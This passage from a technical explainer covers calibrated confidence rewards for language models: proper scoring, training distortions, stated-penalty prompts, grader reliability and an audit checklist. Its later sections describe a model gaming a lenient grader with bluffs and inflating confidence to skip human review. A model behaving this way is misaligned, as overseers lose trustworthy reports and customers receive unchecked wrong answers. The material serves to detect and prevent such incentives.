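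They then asked the model for a percentage and averaged the reward over all thresholds. This works like 100 small bets with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A bet with threshold *t* gains 2(1 - *t*)/100 if the answer is right and loses 2*t*/100 if it is wrong, so it breaks even when the chance of being right is *t*. A model that reports 70% takes the 70 bets with thresholds below 70%. These bets total 0.91 for a right answer and -0.49 for a wrong one, which exactly equal the Damani rewards at 70% confidence.

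Bets of other sizes produce other rewards. If every bet gains the same amount for a right answer, the result is the Brier-log hybrid, which gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 - *c*) for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, this is the scheme that Karlsson and Lunander gave their statistics students.

Tan and colleagues prove that this method covers every smooth reward that meets the weak form of their conditions. Each such reward is a sum of side bets plus a fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones, with the amount for right answers at least as large. Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived nearly the same general form in 1966, but without the best-effort condition.

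#### Results of averaging

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and tested it on problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. It got 75.5% of the 2024 problems right when trained with the averaged reward and 70.5% when rewarded only for correctness. The calibration error, which they measured slightly differently, fell from 0.22 to 0.03. On the harder BeyondAIME set, accuracy was 39.5% compared with 36.1%, and the calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18.

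These results do not show that stating the threshold in the prompt was itself the problem. The penalties in that version had no upper limit and became very large for thresholds near 100%, whereas Wu and colleagues rescaled theirs before averaging. A fairer comparison would use the rescaled penalties in both versions.

On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the maths-trained model got only 5.8% of questions right. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after it, which is still a very large gap of 46 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Wu and colleagues call this on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, much larger models from 2025. It was close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok-4's error was lower, at 0.31.

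They also tried to get the model to report its confidence in each step of a solution, although the grader marked only the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences works poorly because ten steps at 80% each give a plausible 11% for the whole solution without showing which step went wrong. Using the lowest step confidence for the whole solution instead rewards the model for identifying the weakest step. With this method, a correct step had higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication.

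### Rewards that lean one way

Two sound rewards can both favour honesty but differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model overstates or understates its confidence by 20 points. The table shows how much expected reward the model loses in each case. It follows Tan and colleagues' order, from the rewards most likely to leave a model overconfident to those most likely to leave it underconfident.

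| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness plus quadratic penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The researchers designed two families of rewards, Overconfidence and Underconfidence, and the number sets how far each one skews the weighting of side bets. The Overconfidence rewards put more weight on side bets with low thresholds, so exaggeration near the top of the scale carries only a small penalty. The Underconfidence rewards put more weight on side bets with high thresholds.

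In training, the models mostly followed this order. Those trained only on correctness were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank towards the other end of the list. Qwen 3 on DeepMath was the exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its many invalidly formatted answers. The order is relative, so a reward from the "underconfident" end does not necessarily produce an underconfident model. On BigMath, the Damani reward and the hybrid both left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated.

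Ordinary training makes models overconfident, so a developer might want a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. But the hybrid's poor accuracy on DeepMath is a reason to start with the quadratic penalty, which treats the two equally, and change it only if the model is still overconfident.

### Training the confidence report directly

Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to teach a model which number to write. The model tries one number on each attempt, and training adjusts the model according to the reward. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, or piece of text, before it writes one. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability of each confidence value from 0 to 100. It then computes the average squared error across all 101 values, weighted by those probabilities,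 and adjusts the model directly to reduce it.

For example, if an answer is wrong, the adjustment makes 95 much less likely and 5 more likely in a single step. Li and colleagues prove that the average error is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right.

This adjustment uses the quadratic rule without a bonus for correctness, the combination that destroyed accuracy under reinforcement learning. Here it creates no direct pressure to answer wrongly, because it changes only the confidence value, not the answer. For the same reason, it doesn't teach the model to solve more problems.

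The method takes little compute. Li and colleagues used 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with 32 attempts each, or 640,000 answers, but their training also taught the model to solve the problems.

| Model | Average calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
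|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

These are averages over five datasets, four of which the models had not trained on. Calibration improved much less for Qwen, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.42. Damani and colleagues got 0.03 with a related Qwen model, but the two studies used different versions of the model and the questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

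ConfTuner also has a weakness with models that reason at length before answering, though Li and colleagues did not design it for them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-14B, which sometimes mentions a confidence figure while reasoning. In 28% of those cases, the final report differed from that figure by more than 20 points. In one typical response, the model arrived at about 60% in its reasoning and then reported 20%. Gaps this large occurred in 0.5% of cases with the original model and 0.1% with the paper's own method, which uses signals inside the model. The final 20% might still be the better estimate, but a reader who sees both numbers would not know which to believe.

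### Improvements in 2026

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when an overconfident model is trained for accuracy and calibration together, the adjustments that raise its accuracy partly oppose those that improve its calibration. Even an overconfident model tends to be right more often when it reports higher confidence, so making its right answers more common also makes high-confidence responses more common. Correcting its overconfidence makes them less common. This result is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the behaviour that earns the most reward in the end, not how training gets there.

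The paper's remedy is to separate the two aims. Tan and colleagues object that its calibration reward, which is based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper. Without the smoothing, if the reward used the absolute gap for a single answer, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the Damani reward but ask for a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, they subtract a penalty for any difference between the two numbers. When it is wrong, they subtract a penalty for high confidence in the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on maths and on six sets of questions from other subjects:

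| Training | Maths: right answers | Maths: calibration error | Other subjects: right answers | Other subjects: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Behavioural calibration | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 |
| Damani reward | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

The Damani reward lowered maths accuracy by about two points here, more than in the original experiments, and RL-ARC recovered most of the loss. But the two extra penalties together make the reward slightly improper. If both have a weight of 0.5 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting about 63%. Some of the better calibration may therefore come from a push towards caution that happens to offset the model's overconfidence. The same push could worsen calibration in a model that was already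 well calibrated.

In another extension, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions that have several plausible answers. The model gives a set of answers with a confidence for each, rather like the students who write a probability against every option. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidence reports. In a medical test with three diagnoses per patient, the model gave 0.77 right diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for three answers sampled separately from a model trained with the Damani reward, and it used less than half as much text. Its first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%), but on programming tasks the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

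## Testing which lessons hold for trained models

The arithmetic of the mark table is the same for a student and a model, but many other lessons from exams depend on how people read instructions, worry about losses and learn from mistakes. Developers therefore have to test each of these lessons on models. They can start with the advice to explain the marks, since they can state the penalties in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers.

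### Telling a model the rules

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of the time. Each question came with the marking scheme and the minimum confidence a model needed to answer. The confidence thresholds were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A right answer earned 1 mark, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0, 1, 3 or 9 marks respectively.

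With one exception, the models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule also raised every model's average mark:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the consistency check, the model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know".

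At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The models adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough. They may have overestimated their chance of being right, or they may have answered despite their doubts. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Stating the rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. Without instructions about guessing, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and the newer GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. The older model scored higher because it guessed more, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

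#### Tests on other models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They tested ten models, none of them among Kalai's four, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models' stated confidence and the share of questions they declined hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

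Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the right threshold to the confidence the models had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from -0.54 to -0.09 at penalties of 10 or more, after scaling for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but all still scored below zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know their uncertainty and fail to act on it. That explains only part of the low scores, because the models' stated confidence on these questions was 47 to 85 percentage points away from the share they got right.

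A model may also decline more questions without following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share declined, by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

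Individual decisions were also inconsistent: on average, a model declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which makes no sense if its confidence stayed the same. Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. The small models still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share they declined by only about three percentage points.

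*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B declined to answer more often when the stated threshold was higher or its own confidence was lower. But it gave its confidence too little weight, since each extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

Training a model with the threshold in the prompt has had mixed results. The attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. One of Moon's models, trained on only two thresholds above zero, answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions this version answered at a threshold of 75% rose from 5% to 93%.

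*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with stated penalties of up to 100 points. Moon reports that the penalties only partly changed their behaviour, and that the paper's models, each trained for a single penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied afterwards.

Explaining the marks is therefore much less reliable with models than with students. Where the threshold varies between uses, a developer can train the model to report a probability and let ordinary software decide whether to show the answer. A confidence reward suits this setup because the model doesn't need to read the mark table.

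### Dislike of losses

A training procedure that maximises average reward gives no extra weight to losses. A loss of 6 counts twice as much as a loss of 3, so training should not make a model cautious in the way that Dan, the student who counts losses double, is cautious. But developers often process the rewards before using them, which can change how much a large loss counts.

GRPO, a common training method, compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average reward for the group of attempts. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. This normalisation is meant to put easy and hard questions on a similar scale.

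Suppose the model has to predict an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Half its attempts report 70% and half report 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error:

| | Reward for reporting 70% | Reward for reporting 90% | Difference | Difference after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | -0.09 | -0.01 | 0.08 in favour of 90% | 2 in favour of 90% |
| Event does not happen (30%) | -0.49 | -0.81 | 0.32 in favour of 70% | 2 in favour of 70% |

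The honest report is ahead by 0.04 on average before normalisation, but the exaggerated report is ahead by 0.8 afterwards, because its small, frequent gain now counts as much as its large, occasional loss. The same effect then favours reporting 99% over 90%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this drift in two experiments that used a logarithmic reward. In the first, a very simple model predicted yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories whose true rates the researchers had set. With normalisation, it ended up reporting 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without normalisation.

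In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with normalisation and 0.04 without. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

In these experiments, every attempt in a group faced the same outcome. When a model answers exam questions, a group may contain both right and wrong attempts, and normalisation then scales them all by the same factor. The distortion should be worst when the model gives the same answer every time, because the attempts are then all right or all wrong. Overconfidence also does the most harm in these consistent answers. Tan and colleagues trained their models without this normalisation, so it can't explain their results.

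Clipping can mean limiting how far a single training step changes the model or limiting the reward itself. Many methods do the first, and Bereket and Leskovec found that this did not affect calibration, even with a very tight limit. Limiting the reward would change which confidence level is best to choose. If a developer capped every loss in the UCL table at 3 marks, level 3 would give the highest expected mark from 60% confidence upward, and level 2 would never be best.

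Selecting by rank causes a similar problem. Suppose a training method compares two attempts that give the same answer and keeps the one with the higher reward, however small the margin. An attempt at level 3 beats one at level 2 whenever the answer is right, so the method favours level 3 for any answer more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who trains 30 models and keeps the top scorer on a short test has the same problem as a teacher who offers a prize for the top mark.

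All these distortions make large losses count for less, which is the opposite of Dan's problem. A developer can check for them by repeating the experiment with 20 known rates, using the same reward processing as the real training run. If the true rate is 70% and the reports settle at 99%, the fault is in the training procedure, since the reward itself is proper.

### Topics and languages instead of men and women

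The findings about men and women give no reason to expect a similar gap in models. Men and women may differ in how they see their own ability or feel about losing marks, whereas a developer usually has one model answering every question. The audit is still useful if it compares groups of questions instead of groups of students.

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Bengali, and gets 88% of the English questions right but only 64% of the Bengali ones. Overall it is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, yet Bengali speakers get answers that are much less reliable than the model reports. Accuracy at the same reported confidence can also differ between topics, or between question types such as multiple-choice and written-answer.

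Unlike teachers, developers can also ask the same question many times, in different wordings or languages, with no risk that the model remembers its earlier attempts. But repeated attempts are not independent evidence. Tan and colleagues usually collected 16 responses to each test question, and if a question is badly worded, all 16 may fail for the same reason. So when developers shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance could produce, they should keep all the responses to a question together.

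### Practice and unfamiliar questions

UCL students could stop during practice to work out why a confident answer was wrong. A model in training makes far more attempts, but its reward is only a number, which doesn't show whether a mistake came from a misread question or a false belief. The model may learn a general way to judge its answers, or it may learn only which confidence levels suit the training questions.

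Teachers found that practice works best on the kinds of question that will be in the exam, and this seems to hold for models too. Damani and colleagues trained one model on HotpotQA and another on maths, and both were less well calibrated on other subjects. The maths-trained model's calibration error rose from 0.10 on maths to 0.25 elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often high.

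They also tried starting the maths training with 500 worked examples, in which a stronger model had analysed the uncertainty in a solution. On other subjects, this reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18 but also reduced the share of right answers from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge while imitating the examples.

One of their checks needs no answer key, so developers could use it on new questions before anyone has marked the answers. Suppose a question has only one right answer, and a model says "Lima" with 70% confidence on one attempt and "Quito" with 60% on another. The probabilities add up to 130%, so at least one is too high. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidence in competing answers added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar questions the total was often higher, though still closer to 100% than the total for the model trained only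 on correctness.

#### Low confidence everywhere

A model can reduce its calibration error on unfamiliar questions without getting better at judging its answers. The maths-trained model from Wu and colleagues got only about 6% of SimpleQA questions right. Any model that does so badly can reduce its calibration error by lowering its confidence in everything, and one that reported 6% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated. The rise in discrimination from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence of improved judgement. It suggests that some of the skill carries over, although the model was still far from calibrated. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that this proves calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

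Longer training can make discrimination worse even as calibration improves. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this for three training methods, including the one from Damani and colleagues. The models tried few confidence values on each question, so training had few alternatives to compare. An extra stage before this training roughly doubled the number of values they tried, and both calibration and discrimination improved. In Damani's experiments, the original model had little discrimination to lose, which may be why training did not reduce it.

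*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a related problem in programming tasks, where trained models used the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. In an extreme case, Moon trained three versions of one model to state their confidence, and two of them reported 29% for about 99% of answers. Those reports were less overconfident than the original model's, but nobody could use them to decide which answers to check.

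Models still need to be tested on unfamiliar questions even if their reports are corrected afterwards. Moon took a model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, converted it to a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. When he made the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, the models scored worse at a 75% threshold than if they had declined every question. When he made the conversion on PopQA and used it on the trivia questions, the method was too cautious, but at a 50% threshold it still scored higher than telling the models that they could abstain.

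### The grader's verdict or the truth

A model earns a confidence reward by predicting the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. A student can also learn an examiner's habits, such as always giving the mark for a certain phrase, but may still know that the phrase is wrong. The reward gives a model no incentive to distinguish what the grader will accept from what is true.

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an 80% chance of being accepted, so the model does best by reporting 80%. Under the UCL marks, level 3 would give the highest expected mark from a true probability of 75% instead of 80%, and level 2 from 58% instead of 67%. The gap between reported confidence and true probability is larger for answers that are less likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would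 be accepted 44% of the time.

Testing the model with the same grader would not reveal this. If the model reports 80% confidence and the grader accepts 80% of those answers, the calibration looks perfect. The model may also learn to get more answers accepted without getting more right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that such graders may occasionally accept a bluff. If so, training can reward long or bluffing answers and high confidence in them.

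Simple matching programs tend to make the opposite mistake and reject right answers that are worded differently. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its text matched the reference. The low calibration error therefore measures how well the model predicted a match, which for short answers is probably close to, but not the same as, how well it predicted being right.

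Moon checked his graders against 240 randomly chosen, carefully labelled replies. The main grading model agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, a second model 95.4% and a matching program 83.8%. With the main grader, the tested models' decisions to answer were weakly consistent with their stated confidence, but this result disappeared with the matching program.

Part of the difficulty was deciding which replies counted as "I don't know". The main grader classed 20.4% of replies to the stated rule as abstentions, but more than a third of these had no statement of abstention in the first sentence. The matching program checked only the first sentence for a clear statement, so it counted almost no abstentions for three of the four model families. Certainty-based marking largely avoids this problem because students must tick a certainty level or leave the answer blank. A developer can require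 a model to report its confidence in a similarly fixed format.

Adding a second grader is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The safest test is to have people mark a random sample of answers without seeing the model's confidence or the first grader's verdict. They should also mark some extra high-confidence answers, since grading mistakes there may be rare but can do the most damage.

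### When the report decides who checks the answer

A student's confidence report in an exam usually affects only the mark, but a working model's report may also determine how its answer is handled. For example, a company might send level 3 answers straight to customers and have an employee check the rest. If the company also rewards the model for quick replies, the model can gain by reporting level 3 just to avoid the delay of review.

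Suppose escaping review is worth one extra mark, whether or not the answer is right. Level 3 then earns 4 marks for a right answer and loses 5 for a wrong one, so its expected mark is 9*p* - 5. This equals level 1's expected mark, *p*, at 62.5%:

| Level | Marks, right / wrong | Best without the extra mark | Best with the extra mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | below 67% | below 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 / -2 | 67% to 80% | never |
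| 3 | 3 / -6, or 4 / -5 with the extra mark | above 80% | above 62.5% |

At 62.5%, level 2 is worth 0.5 marks, compared with 0.625 for the other two levels. Level 3 is worth the most above that point and level 1 below it.

One extra mark could have a large effect on customers. If 1,000 true-false answers had chances of being right spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then with honest reports 400 would skip review and about 40 of those would be wrong. With the extra mark, 750 would skip review and about 141 of those would be wrong.

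The company could restore the 80% threshold by raising the level 3 penalty from 6 marks to 11, if it knew that escaping review was worth exactly one mark. It would rarely know this, because the benefit may come indirectly through customer ratings or the number of tasks finished. A better solution is to give the same extra mark to answers that go to review, so that every result rises by one and the best choice of level stays the same.

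The company should also review some level 3 answers at random. Reviewing one in five would do little to remove the incentive, because the average benefit of level 3 would fall only to 0.8 marks, and level 3 would still earn the most marks on average when the model is at least 65% sure. But without these reviews, the company would check only the answers the model was less sure about and have no direct evidence of how accurate its level 3 answers are.

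A model may also score higher by reporting low confidence and handing a reviewer work it could have done itself, if the reviewer corrects its mistakes and the model gets credit for the corrected answers.

A developer can test for either effect by giving the model the same questions under two prompts, one stating that a person will check every answer and the other that level 3 answers will go out unchecked. If the model uses level 3 more often under the second prompt, its reports depend on something besides its chance of being right. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may have learned the habit in training and keep it under both prompts. To detect such a habit, the developer would need to train one version with the outside benefit and one without, then compare how often their level 3 answers are right.

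### Auditing a trained model

A developer should run the audit on questions not used in training and repeat it after any later stage of training. Moon found that training models on which replies people prefer raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Each group also needs enough questions, because with 400 different questions answered at 80% confidence, chance alone can move the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points in either direction.

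| What to check | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Plot the expected reward at each confidence level, including any benefit from avoiding review | A level is never best, or a wrong answer earns more than a right one |
| The training procedure | Use the same reward processing on events with known probabilities | Reports drift towards 0% or 100% |
| Effort | Compare accuracy on easy and hard questions with a model trained only for correctness | Accuracy falls on hard questions, or "Unknown" appears with 0% confidence |
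| Calibration and discrimination | Track both throughout training and count the different values the model reports | Calibration improves while right and wrong answers get the same few values |
| Unfamiliar questions | Test new topics, languages and question types separately | A good overall figure hides a group with a large gap |
| Contradictory answers | Ask each question several times and add up the confidence in competing answers | The total is well above 100% |
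| The grader | Have people mark a random sample and extra high-confidence answers | People reject confident answers that the grader accepted |
| Stated thresholds, if the model decides when to answer | Change the threshold and the wording of the prompt separately | Wording changes its decisions more than the threshold does |
| Outside consequences | Vary whether high confidence avoids review, and review some of those answers at random | The model claims high confidence more often when nobody will check |
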